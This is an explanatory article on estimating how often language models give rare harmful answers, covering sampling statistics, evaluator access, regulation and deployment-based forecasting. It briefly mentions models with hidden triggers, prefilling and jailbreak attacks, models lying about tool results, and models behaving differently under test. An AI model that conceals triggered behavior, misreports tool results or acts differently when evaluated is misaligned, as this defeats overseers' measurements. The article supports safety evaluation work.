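# Estimating a Language Model's Rare Harmful Behaviors from Sampled Outputs Alone

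## Rare harmful outputs and what an outside evaluator can see

AI safety testers try to estimate how often a language model gives a harmful answer. A language model is a program that continues text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on one. Developers train these models to refuse dangerous requests and to behave well in general. After this training, harmful answers can be as rare as one in ten thousand or one in a million. A test with a few hundred questions will usually miss answers this rare, but a model with hundreds of millions of users will produce them daily.

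The problem is harder for evaluators outside the company that built the model, such as independent testing groups or regulators, because they can often only send prompts and read the answers. They must also decide what counts as harmful. With thousands of answers to sort, they usually leave that decision to a grader, which may be a person, a simple classifier or another language model.

### How a model draws an answer

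A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If token i has the score z_i, its probability is

P(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. It repeats these steps until it draws a token that marks the end of the answer. Models that "reason" before answering produce their reasoning the same way, so chance affects the reasoning too.

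T is the temperature. At T = 1, the software samples from the model's own probabilities. Lower values favor the likely tokens more, and higher values flatten the differences. Suppose a response to a request for bomb-making instructions has only two possible first tokens: one that opens a refusal, with probability 0.9999 at T = 1, and one that opens a set of instructions, with probability 0.0001. At T = 0.5, the probability of the dangerous opening drops to about one in a hundred million. At T = 2, it rises to about one in a hundred. In the limit as T approaches zero, known as greedy decoding, the software always picks the most likely token, so the dangerous opening never appears.

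A model's answer can go different ways at many points, and the probability of the whole answer is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it. Suppose one answer in a hundred opens with "Here is" instead of "I can't", and one in a hundred of those goes on to give harmful instructions while the rest end in a refusal. The harmful answer then has a probability of one in ten thousand. Someone who sends the same prompt 10,000 times may well get 9,999 refusals and one set of instructions, though only the random draws differ between attempts.

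### Rare prompts and rare answers

The chance that a sampled answer to one fixed prompt x shows the harmful behavior is the prompt's *elicitation probability*, a term from Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. It has the symbol p(x), and it belongs to a model together with its sampling settings, since a change of temperature changes it. The *failure rate* μ is the average of p(x) over some stated distribution of prompts, the reference distribution:

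μ = E[p(x)], with x drawn from the reference distribution

A low μ can arise in two ways. Suppose model A behaves perfectly except when a prompt contains a certain trigger, a feature of the input that switches the harmful behavior on. One prompt in a million contains the trigger, and model A fails on every such prompt. Model B has no trigger, but has a one-in-a-million chance of failing on each prompt. Both models have μ = 0.000001.

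Models A and B pose different problems for an evaluator. For model A, p(x) is either 0 or 1, so one answer per prompt is enough and the evaluator has to search for a prompt that triggers harm. Any prompt will do for model B, but the evaluator has to sample many answers. The same difference matters to a malicious user, who can use A's trigger at will after finding it. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal, et al., 2026) draws this distinction between the distribution of inputs and the distribution of outputs. It points out that existing safety tests mostly explore the inputs, using varied or adversarial prompts and taking only one or a few answers to each.

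Two further quantities describe what happens when a model receives n prompts x₁, …, x_n. Jones and colleagues define the *worst-query risk* as the largest elicitation probability among them:

max p(x_i), for i = 1, …, n

For model B the worst prompt is never worse than one in a million, however many prompts arrive. For model A it jumps to 1 as soon as a single prompt contains the trigger. The other quantity is the *aggregate risk*, the chance of at least one harmful answer when the model answers each prompt once:

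1 − (1 − p(x₁)) × (1 − p(x₂)) × … × (1 − p(x_n))

If the prompts are independent draws from the reference distribution, each factor averages out to 1 − μ, and the chance of at least one failure becomes

1 − (1 − μ)^n

The aggregate risk is the same for A and B because it depends only on μ. It doesn't distinguish risk concentrated in a few prompts from risk spread thinly over all of them, which is a reason to estimate the risk of the worst prompt as well.

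With a failure rate of one in a million, the formula gives the following.

| Number of prompts, n | Expected harmful answers, nμ | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 63.2% |
| 10,000,000 | 10 | 99.995% |
| 1,000,000,000 | 1,000 | practically certain |

If a model answers one query in a million harmfully, an evaluator with a thousand prompts has a 99.9% chance of seeing no harmful answers. A service that handles a billion queries a day would give about a thousand harmful answers a day, or one every 86 seconds. Angell and colleagues put the daily use of language models in the billions of queries. A thousand rude replies a day are a nuisance, but Jones and colleagues note that for the gravest harms, a single failure can be catastrophic.

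In the middle row of the table, the expected number of failures is one, but the chance of at least one failure is about 63%. A footnote in Angell and colleagues' paper puts this chance at 1 because it uses the approximation nμ, which is accurate only when nμ is small.

The formula also assumes that failures are independent, but in real traffic they are not. People copy prompts from one another, and a phrasing that gets past a model's training can spread within hours. The expected number of failures is still nμ if μ is the right average for the traffic. But the failures come in bursts, with more days without failures and some days with many, so the chance of at least one failure in a day can be lower than the formula gives.

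### Ten thousand answers to the same question

Given enough computing power, an evaluator can measure how much harm a model's rare answers to ordinary prompts contain, as Angell and colleagues did. They took 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public benchmark of questions that a safe model should refuse, such as a request for help writing a deceptive email that gets people to reveal their banking details. They used the requests unchanged, without jailbreaks, which are rewordings designed to get around a model's safety training.

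The researchers put the requests to five open-weight models with safety training. Each model answered every request once with greedy decoding and 10,000 times at temperature 1, for a total of 3.13 million sampled answers per model. A grading model made for the benchmark scored every answer at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and the researchers counted scores of 0.75 and above as harmful.

| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
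|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

For Llama-3.1-8B, the count rose from 5 requests to about 230. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five models on either measure, it rose from 1 to 56. The ranking also changed. The larger Llama model failed on fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B when each request got few samples, but on more after about 1,000 samples each. A test that takes one answer per prompt can therefore rank two models in the wrong order.

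A request counts in the right-hand column after a single harmful answer, so its p(x) might be one in ten thousand or one in three. Part of the rise may come from the change of decoding method, because a request that draws a harmful answer 30% of the time can still have a harmless greedy answer. The change of method probably doesn't explain the whole rise, since the count kept climbing for every model as the samples accumulated.

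Grader error is the more serious worry. Counting requests with at least one flagged answer in 10,000 magnifies the grader's false alarms. If it wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000, about 63% of requests would show a "harmful" answer even from a model that never gave one. The Olmo result gives some reassurance. If the grader erred equally often on all five models, its false-alarm rate could not have been much above two in 100,000, or it would have wrongly flagged more than 17.9% of Olmo's requests. False alarms at that rate could account for all of Olmo's flagged requests but only a modest part of Llama's. However, the equal error rate is a guess, and the grader might raise more false alarms on a model that gives wordier refusals.

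The requests that never drew a harmful answer (82% of requests for Olmo) may still draw one. Ten thousand harmless answers to a request give an upper bound on p(x), but its true value could be anywhere below that bound. Estimating smaller probabilities by brute-force sampling soon takes too much computation, and Angell and colleagues went on to use a more efficient method that requires the model's weights.

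### Three kinds of access

Angell and colleagues worked with models that anyone can download, so they could set the temperature, draw millions of answers and inspect the models' internals. Evaluators of a commercial model have only the access the company grants, and what they can estimate depends heavily on which of three kinds of access they get.

With *sample-only access*, or black-box access, the evaluator chooses the prompts and sees only the text that the model returns. With *token-probability access*, the evaluator can also see the probability that the model gives to each token, ideally for any text the evaluator supplies. A harmful answer with a probability of one in ten billion will almost never turn up in a sample, but an evaluator who can submit the text of that answer can get its probability directly. With *weight access*, the evaluator can run the model and can inspect and modify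 its parameters, which are the numbers set by training, and the internal activations it computes as it runs.

Besides plain sampling, some services have let evaluators write the start of an answer for the model to continue, which developers call prefilling. An evaluator who prefills "Here are the steps" can measure how often the model complies after that opening, but not how often it would have opened that way on its own. In one measurement of this kind, Jones and colleagues recorded the probability of a telling keyword in the instructions for a dangerous chemical, given the preceding words of the answer. They note that this is a fair measure of risk only if an attacker can prefill.

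*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) draws the lines a little differently, distinguishing black-box, grey-box and white-box access. Its grey-box category includes token probabilities, fine-tuning the model on one's own data, and a limited view of the model's activations. Its black-box category is broad enough to include sampling from a "helpful-only" version of the model, which was never trained to refuse. An evaluator who can sample from that version still sees only text, but the harmful behavior is common in the model that produces it.

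### What evaluators get at the end of 2026

Anyone with an account can test a commercial model through its API, the interface programs use to send prompts and receive answers. For the leading models, users now effectively get only sampled outputs, with fewer controls than a few years ago.

OpenAI's developer guide *Using GPT-6* rules out token probabilities and temperature settings while the model's reasoning is on. Developers can lift this restriction by turning reasoning off on GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not on GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. Any probabilities they get this way describe the model without its reasoning, which may fail at a different rate. Experience with the previous generation suggests that the feature is also unreliable in practice. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, one user reported tests of models between GPT-5.1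 and GPT-5.4 with reasoning off. The user could get the probability of each sampled token, but requests for two or more alternative tokens produced server errors on every model except GPT-5.1.

Anthropic's compatibility layer, which lets programs written for OpenAI's models use Claude, ignores requests for token probabilities and always returns that field empty, according to the *OpenAI SDK compatibility* page. For Claude 4.7 and later, a temperature below 1 causes an error, and the layer reduces anything above 1 to 1. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* also lists prefilling among the requests that return an error.

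*Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced token probabilities for Gemini on Google's Vertex AI platform in July 2025. A later post on Google's developer forum, *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* (J_Kvt), reported that the older Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned them but the newer models did not. Someone who appears to be on Google's staff replied that this is intended for the whole 3.X series, but did not address Gemini 4.

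One advantage of a fixed temperature is that the samples come from the same settings that ordinary users get. But an evaluator can't raise the temperature of Claude Fable 5.2, which would be the cheapest way to make rare answers more common, and can't repeat the greedy half of Angell and colleagues' experiment on it. The other half can be repeated, but it is expensive. At Anthropic's price of $40 per million output tokens, 10,000 answers of 300 tokens each cost $120 for one prompt and nearly $38,000 for all 313, before counting any tokens the model uses for reasoning.

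Evaluators who work with a company before a model's release sometimes get more access than the public. Charnock and colleagues find that black-box access is still common, though some recent evaluators could also read the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning that precedes its answer. Evaluators also have little time with the model. The outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had it for no more than a week. Companies have reason to be cautious about giving more access, because outsiders can use token probabilities to work out trade secrets such as details of a model's architecture.

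The best-documented cases of deeper access involve METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems. For its review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) received the unredacted report and other materials. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* covers part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which relied heavily on non-public evidence, including internal tests of AI research ability and a survey of model use inside the company. METR had received some of this evidence through other collaborations. Charnock and colleagues would class such internal reports and data as model *information*, which they distinguish from model access. An evaluator can learn from this information what the company has measured, but can't use it to score a text or run the weights, and still has to sample to check a failure rate independently.

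In the European Union, developers now have a legal reason to give evaluators access to their models. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which independent experts drafted under Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, gives makers of the most capable models a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signing is voluntary, and companies may show compliance in other ways. But the European Commission has been able to enforce the underlying rules since August 2, 2026, and according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), it can request access to models.

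Signatories to the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice must have independent external evaluators test their models. The Code's Wikipedia article lists two exemptions, for a model that is "similarly safe" to one already shown to comply and for a company that cannot find a qualified evaluator. Charnock and colleagues report that, under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, several times what the evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had. Developers must also give evaluators "appropriate" access, which may mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative, but the Code does not specify what any of these involves. Charnock and colleagues interpret black-box access as meeting the best-practice standard and token probabilities as part of the state of the art. On that reading, a company that allows only sampling could claim to follow best practice.

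## What a given number of samples can rule out

Suppose an evaluator draws 100,000 prompts from the reference distribution, samples one answer to each, and finds nothing harmful. The failure rate could still be above zero, but the evaluator can rule out any rate that would make this result very unlikely.

### The bound from a clean run

If each answer is harmful with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that n answers are all harmless is (1 − p)^n. This chance shrinks as p grows. By convention, evaluators reject any p that would make a clean run less than 5% likely, so the largest p they can't reject solves

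(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so the 95% upper limit is

p ≈ 3 / n

If n independent samples contain no failures, the 95% upper confidence limit on the probability of failure is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. The 99% limit is about 4.6/n. The limit applies to the failure rate μ if each answer comes from a fresh prompt, and to a single prompt's elicitation probability p(x) if that prompt is sent n times.

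If none of 100,000 sampled answers is harmful, the true rate of harmful answers could still be 3 in 100,000. At a billion queries a day, that would be 30,000 harmful answers a day.

The 95% means that, whatever the true rate is, an evaluator who follows this rule will set a limit below it at most 5% of the time. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that this particular model's rate is under the limit. That chance depends on what the evaluator believed beforehand.

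### Ruling out, detecting and measuring

Ruling out a rate p takes 3/p clean answers. An evaluator may instead want to be sure of catching a model that really does fail at rate p. To see at least one failure with probability 1 − η, the evaluator needs (1 − p)^n to be no more than η, which takes about

n = ln(1/η) / p

*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) calculates how many test prompts it takes to detect a trigger that appears in one prompt in a thousand. The trigger first appears after 1,000 prompts on average, but an evaluator who stops there has a 37% chance of missing it. A 95% chance of detection requires 2,996 prompts, and a 99% chance requires 4,606.

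At η = 5%, ruling out a rate takes the same number of samples as detecting it, but an attempt to rule out a rate can fail even when the model's true rate is below it. Suppose the target is a rate below 1 in 100,000 and the budget is 300,000 answers. A model with a true rate of 1 in a million has a 74% chance of producing no failures. A model with a true rate of 1 in 200,000 also meets the target, but its chance is only 22%. To pass reliably, a model needs a true rate far below the target.

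Measuring a failure rate p takes many more samples than ruling it out. The standard error of the rate observed in n samples is √(p(1 − p)/n). For small p, the relative standard error is about 1/√(np), or one over the square root of the expected number of failures. A relative error of 10% therefore takes about 100 failures, or 100/p samples. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, which takes ten million samples to measure this precisely.

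The table puts a price on each task, again for 300-token answers from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* and without the cost of the prompts.

| Rate p | Rule out at 95% confidence, or detect with 95% probability | Detect with 99% probability | Measure with 10% standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 ($36) | 4,600 ($55) | 100,000 ($1,200) |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 ($360) | 46,000 ($550) | 1 million ($12,000) |
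| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 ($3,600) | 460,000 ($5,500) | 10 million ($120,000) |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million ($36,000) | 4.6 million ($55,000) | 100 million ($1.2 million) |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million ($360,000) | 46 million ($550,000) | 1 billion ($12 million) |

If the model also writes 3,000 tokens of reasoning per answer at the same price per token, every cost rises elevenfold. OpenAI charges $0.50 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper model, so ruling out a rate of 1 in 10 million would cost about $4,500 instead of $360,000.

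The sample budget becomes unmanageable when the evaluator has to rule out failures across a large deployment. To rule out more than one expected failure in N queries, the evaluator has to show that p is below 1/N, which takes 3N clean answers, or three times as many as the deployment itself will produce. For a service with a billion queries a day, ruling out more than one expected harmful answer a year would take about 1.1 trillion clean answers and cost $13 billion.

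### Exact intervals when failures turn up

After one or more failures, the evaluator can put a lower limit on the rate as well as an upper one. The standard method is the Clopper–Pearson interval, which comes straight from the binomial distribution, the distribution of the number of failures in n independent answers. After s failures, the upper limit p_U is the rate at which s or fewer failures would have a 2.5% chance, and the lower limit p_L is the rate at which s or more would have a 2.5% chance:

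P(s or fewer failures | p_U) = 0.025

P(s or more failures | p_L) = 0.025

For 10,000 answers, the intervals are as follows.

| Harmful answers in 10,000 | 95% interval for the rate, per 10,000 answers |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 3.7 |
| 1 | 0.025 to 5.6 |
| 10 | 4.8 to 18 |
| 100 | 81 to 121 |

Ten failures in 10,000 samples give an interval for the failure rate from 4.8 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.8 × 10⁻³, almost a factor of four. A single failure proves that the rate isn't zero but gives only a very rough estimate of it, since the ends of its interval differ by a factor of more than 200.

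The upper limit in the top row is 3.7/n instead of 3/n because a two-sided interval splits its 5% error equally between the two ends. An evaluator who needs only the upper limit can put the whole 5% there, but should decide to do so before seeing the data. The one-sided limit is then 3/n after no failures, 4.7/n after one and 6.3/n after two.

The textbook interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, works badly for rare failures. For ten failures in 10,000 answers, it gives 3.8 to 16 per 10,000, which is too low at both ends. With no failures, the estimated standard error is zero, so the interval is just the point zero, even after a test of only five answers. The 95% Clopper–Pearson interval is safer because it contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, and often more.

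### New prompts or more answers to the same prompt

The formulas so far assume independent answers. An evaluator collecting N answers can take one from each of N different prompts, or k from each of m prompts, where mk = N. These plans can give very different results.

Let f_i be the fraction of harmful answers to prompt i. The evaluator estimates μ by averaging f_i over the m prompts. For a fixed prompt, f_i varies around p(x_i) with variance p(x_i)(1 − p(x_i))/k, because the answers are random. The prompts are random too, so p(x_i) itself varies from draw to draw, with variance Var(p(x)). Adding the two and averaging over m independent prompts gives

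Var = Var(p(x))/m + E[p(x)(1 − p(x))]/(mk)

Extra answers per prompt reduce only the second term. If the total mk is fixed, the second term doesn't change, and the first is smallest when k = 1, so the best way to estimate μ is to sample one answer to each of N prompts. The variance is then exactly μ(1 − μ)/N, however unevenly the failures are spread over prompts, so all the earlier formulas hold.

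The loss from repeating prompts depends on how failures are distributed across them. If every prompt has the same small chance of failure, Var(p(x)) is zero and a repeat is as good as a new prompt. If a few prompts always fail and the rest never do, the second term is zero and repeats add no information.

Most models probably fall in between. Suppose one prompt in a thousand draws a harmful answer 10% of the time and the others never do, so the overall failure rate μ is 1 in 10,000. An evaluator who takes one answer to each of 100,000 prompts expects ten failures and has less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of seeing none. An evaluator who takes 100 answers to each of 1,000 prompts also expects ten failures, but has a 37% chance of seeing none, because the sample may not include any bad prompts. If this evaluator sees no failures, treats the 100,000 answers as independent and reports a 95% upper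 limit of 3 in 100,000, that limit is less than a third of the true rate. This error happens 37% of the time, although a 95% limit should be wrong at most 5% of the time.

Survey statisticians express the loss as a *design effect*, 1 + (k − 1)ρ, where ρ = Var(p(x))/(μ(1 − μ)) measures how strongly failures cluster by prompt. Here ρ is about 0.1 and the design effect is about 11, so the 100,000 answers carry as much information about μ as about 9,200 independent ones. But an evaluator who has seen no failures can't estimate ρ. The only upper limit on μ that holds however failures cluster is 3/m, where m is the number of prompts. For 1,000 prompts that is 3 in 1,000, no matter how many clean answers each prompt gets.

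Kim and colleagues found that failures clustered strongly in a setting where they could test nearly every prompt. They turned school math problems into templates with interchangeable names and numbers, and generated about 100,000 versions of each. In one template, 82% of the failures of the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b came from versions in which two-sevenths of the golf balls were blue. In another, 86% of a Qwen math model's failures came from versions with one cup of water, because the model started converting cups to teaspoons. In a third example, 81% of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's failures came from versions that shared one value.

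These are arithmetic errors, not harmful answers, and the researchers' counting method exaggerates the clustering. They took a majority vote over many answers to each prompt, which filters out one-off mistakes and leaves the consistent ones. The clustering grew stronger as they added votes. Still, the experiment shows that new prompts generated from a few templates can be poor substitutes for independent ones. For example, even a million prompts from templates without sevenths would miss errors that occur only with sevenths.

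Sampling one prompt repeatedly is the right choice for estimating p(x), for instance to find the worst prompt in a set. After k clean answers to a prompt, the upper limit on its elicitation probability is 3/k at 95% confidence. In Angell and colleagues' experiment, 257 requests never drew a harmful answer from Olmo-3-7B in 10,000 samples each, so each has a limit of 3 in 10,000, if the grader missed nothing. But with 257 such limits, some could easily be wrong. For 95% confidence that all of them hold at once, the limit must rise to ln(257/0.05)/10,000, or 8.5 in 10,000.

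Repeats are also right when the reference distribution is a fixed list and the evaluator uses the whole list. The choice of prompts then adds no error, and more answers are the only way to improve the estimate. And they can make sense when good prompts are expensive. If a new prompt costs c_p to write and check and an answer costs c_a, the best number of answers per prompt for estimating μ is

k = √((c_p/c_a) × E[p(x)(1 − p(x))]/Var(p(x)))

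With prompts at $1, answers at 1.2 cents and the clustering in the example above, this comes to about 27.

### Stopping before or after the planned number

Evaluators usually look at the results as they arrive, stopping when the answer seems clear and drawing more samples when it doesn't. This can invalidate an ordinary 95% confidence interval, whose guarantee holds only when the sample size doesn't depend on the results.

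Restarting a test after each failure can produce a clean run by chance. A model with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 has a 5% chance of giving 30,000 clean answers in a row. If the evaluator blames each failure on a bad prompt or a glitch and starts a new run, the chance of at least one clean run in ten attempts is 40%. Reporting only the clean run would be badly misleading.

The upper limit that a run of clean answers places on the failure rate stays valid even if the evaluator checks after every answer. The evaluator can update the limit to 3/n after n clean answers and keep the last value when the first failure occurs. If the true failure rate is p, this limit is too low only when the run lasts beyond about 3/p answers, which has at most a 5% chance of happening.

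An ordinary confidence interval can lose its stated coverage if the evaluator continues after a failure and recomputes the interval whenever they choose. *Anytime-valid* bounds avoid this by holding at every sample size at once. One construction treats the test as a series of bets. For each candidate rate p, an imaginary gambler starts with $1 and bets against p at odds that would be fair if p were the true rate. By Ville's inequality, the chance of ever turning $1 into $20 in a fair game is at most 1 in 20. The evaluator can therefore stop at any time and reject every p against which the gambler has reached $20.

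If the gambler spreads the stake evenly over all alternative rates from 0 to 1, their wealth after s failures in n answers is

M_n(p) = ∫ q^s (1 − q)^(n − s) dq / (p^s (1 − p)^(n − s)), with q running from 0 to 1

After 100,000 clean answers, this betting strategy rules out rates above about 1.5 in 10,000, which is five times the rule-of-three limit. For ten failures in 10,000 answers, it gives an interval of 1.6 to 32 per 10,000, compared with 4.8 to 18 for the Clopper–Pearson interval. The gambler can remove most of the extra width by putting half the stake on a rate of exactly zero and spreading the other half as before. A clean run of n answers then gives a limit of at most 3.7/n, and the gambler can keep betting with the spread half after a failure.

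To measure a failure rate p with a relative error of about 10%, an evaluator can keep sampling until the 100th failure. This works whatever p is, whereas setting the sample size n to 100/p requires knowing p in advance. But the number of samples needed is open-ended, and a very safe model might not produce 100 failures in any practical number of samples.

### Kinds of failure not yet seen

Failures come in kinds, and an evaluator who has found several will want to know how many of the model's future failures will be of a new kind. I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed a way to estimate this. If f₁ is the number of kinds that have turned up exactly once in n answers, the chance that the next answer shows a new kind of failure is about

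f₁ / n

Suppose we set aside one of the n answers at random. It shows a kind of failure missing from all the others only if that kind occurred once, and the chance of picking such an answer is f₁/n. The next answer the evaluator draws has almost the same chance of showing a kind of failure not yet seen.

Suppose a million answers to different prompts contain 40 failures of 12 kinds, and seven of those kinds occur only once. The overall failure rate is about 40 per million, and the estimated rate of failures of kinds not in the sample is seven per million, or about 18% of all failures. At a billion queries a day, the model would produce about 7,000 of these new kinds of failure daily. Because a count of seven is small, this estimate could easily be off by a factor of two.

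The estimate depends on how finely the evaluator sorts failures, since narrower categories produce more kinds with a single example. Repeated answers to the same prompt tend to fail in the same way, which turns single examples into multiple ones and makes the list of kinds look more complete than it is. When there are no failures, f₁ and the estimate are both zero, so the evaluator has to go back to 3/n, which covers all kinds of failure together. Neither method measures how harmful the missing kinds are.

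### The precedent of aircraft software

Aviation engineers faced the same problem decades ago. Civil aircraft were commonly required to have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. Requirements like this prompted Littlewood and Strigini to write *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993), as they recalled in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). In the 1993 paper, they defended the limit as reasonable. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

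In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, published the same year, Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to check such a requirement by running the software and watching for failures. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight has a mean time to failure of ten billion hours. One copy would run for an average of 1.1 million years before failing, and with ten thousand copies running at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years.

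Even then, one failure wouldn't be enough to tell a good system from one that fails ten times as often. Butler and Finelli show that if a test based on one failure has a 5% chance of rejecting the good system, it would accept the bad one more than half the time. To reduce the chance of accepting the bad system to about 1%, the test has to run until the third failure, which takes 342 years with 10,000 copies.

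They found the test feasible in one case, when a system receives inputs rarely in normal use and testers can feed it inputs much faster. If a system handles one input a day and testers can check each input in a tenth of a second, the test would take 1.3 years. Language models share part of this advantage because evaluators can send thousands of separate queries in parallel, so they don't need to wait a century for ten million answers. But a popular model also receives its real queries in parallel, by the billion, so parallel testing does little to help evaluators match the number of queries in deployment.

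Finding and fixing failures has diminishing returns. Littlewood and Strigini explain that the most frequent faults show up first, so each successive fault takes longer to find and fixing it removes less risk. They cite data from large software systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from repair records for six programs and estimated that finding the last bug that kept a program from meeting the aviation target would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

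Repairing a program can also introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini see no way to gain confidence in the repaired program except another long run without failures. The same applies when a developer retrains a model after an evaluator reports a harmful answer. The earlier harmless answers came from a different model, so the evaluator has to start counting again from zero unless there is some argument that the retraining changed nothing else.

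According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for its most demanding safety level, with the caveat that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

### What a prior adds and hides

Littlewood and Strigini preferred a Bayesian approach, in which the evaluator starts with a probability distribution over possible failure rates, the *prior*, and updates it with the test results. For an observer who starts out ignorant, they find that after t₀ hours without failure, the chance of at least t more is

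t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A system that has run for some time without failing has a 50% chance of running as long again without failing. For a 50% chance of a billion hours without failure, the observer must already have seen a billion. Likewise, after 100,000 answers without a failure, there is a 50% chance that the next 100,000 will also have none, and a 1 in 10,000 chance that a service handling a billion queries a day will get through a day without one.

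An evaluator who knows more can choose a prior that reflects it. The usual choice for a failure rate is a Beta distribution, whose two parameters a and b act roughly like a count of earlier failures and a count of earlier clean answers. After s failures in n answers, Beta(a, b) becomes

Beta(a + s, b + n − s)

With the flat prior Beta(1, 1), 100,000 answers with no harmful behavior give an upper limit of 3 in 100,000, the same as the rule of three. With the prior Beta(1, 1,000,000), the limit is 2.7 in a million, about eleven times lower. The prior alone put the limit at 3 in a million, so the test barely lowered it. A reader who sees only the final limit can't tell how little the test contributed.

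A strong prior may be justified, but Littlewood and Strigini doubt that the usual evidence for one is strong enough. Suppose a company's last ten models all met some safety target. If the eleventh is a similar product of the same process, and the evaluator began with no opinion about that process, the chance that it meets the target is 11 in 12. The remaining 1-in-12 chance that it misses the target is far too large to support a claim about one answer in a million. Littlewood and Strigini add that the assumptions are probably optimistic, since each new product differs from earlier ones.

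One remedy is to report results for a range of priors, as *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) does. In the paper's introductory example, a coin lands heads three times in ten, and each parameter of the Beta prior can be anything from 1 to 3. The paper gives a range of 0.31 to 0.38 for the expected chance of heads, but the priors it lists allow 0.29 to 0.43. For the 100,000 clean answers above, an evaluator who varies b from 1 to a million would report upper limits from 2.7 in a million to 3 in 100,000. The width of that range shows how much the prior contributed to the tighter limit.

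The full method is hierarchical, dividing a model's tasks into domains such as coding, and each domain into subdomains such as basic Python. Subdomains in the same domain share a prior, so results in one shift the estimates for the others, and the estimate for a subdomain with few tests relies more on results from the rest of the domain. The method then weights the results by how often users request each kind of task, and can estimate the probability that the next n tasks will all succeed. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues tried it on four models from OpenAI and Anthropic, using two coding and two reading benchmarks on which the models scored between 42% and 91%. At those scores failures are common, so the data soon outweigh any reasonable prior.

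When harms are rare, the estimates depend much more on the shared prior. If a model gives harmless answers in nine well-tested areas of chemistry, the method will lower the estimated failure rate in a tenth area that has barely been tested. That is reasonable if the model's refusals depend on some general ability to recognize dangerous requests, but wrong if its safety training left out the tenth area.

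## What the measured rate refers to: prompts, grader and test conditions

A confidence interval for a failure rate accounts only for random sampling error. The measured rate can also be wrong because the prompts differ from what real users send, the grader mislabels answers, or the model behaves differently in a test. Each of these problems can change the rate by a factor of ten or more, and a larger sample does not correct them.

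### Forecasting from real conversations

An evaluator who wants to know how often a model will fail in use needs prompts like those its users will send. Developers already have a good source, which is people's conversations with the previous model. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested how well OpenAI can forecast a new model's misbehavior from such conversations. Their method, deployment simulation, has five steps:

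1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Run an automated audit of the replies to look for new kinds of misbehavior.
4. Fix a grader for each kind of misbehavior, and use the share of replies it flags as the forecast.
5. After the release, run the same graders on the new model's real conversations and compare.

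The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering the reasoning versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. It tracked 20 categories of misbehavior, such as hateful content and lying about a tool's results. The conversations came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The sample excluded enterprise customers, API traffic and conversations with attached files, so the forecasts don't cover those uses.

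Across 60 pairs of category and release, the forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. A forecast of no change would probably correlate well too, because some kinds of misbehavior are always much more common than others. For GPT-5.4, the researchers compared their method, deployment simulation, with that forecast. Deployment simulation came closer to the actual rate in 11 of the 20 categories but was no better on average (p = 0.66). It did better among the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, coming closer in 8 of them.

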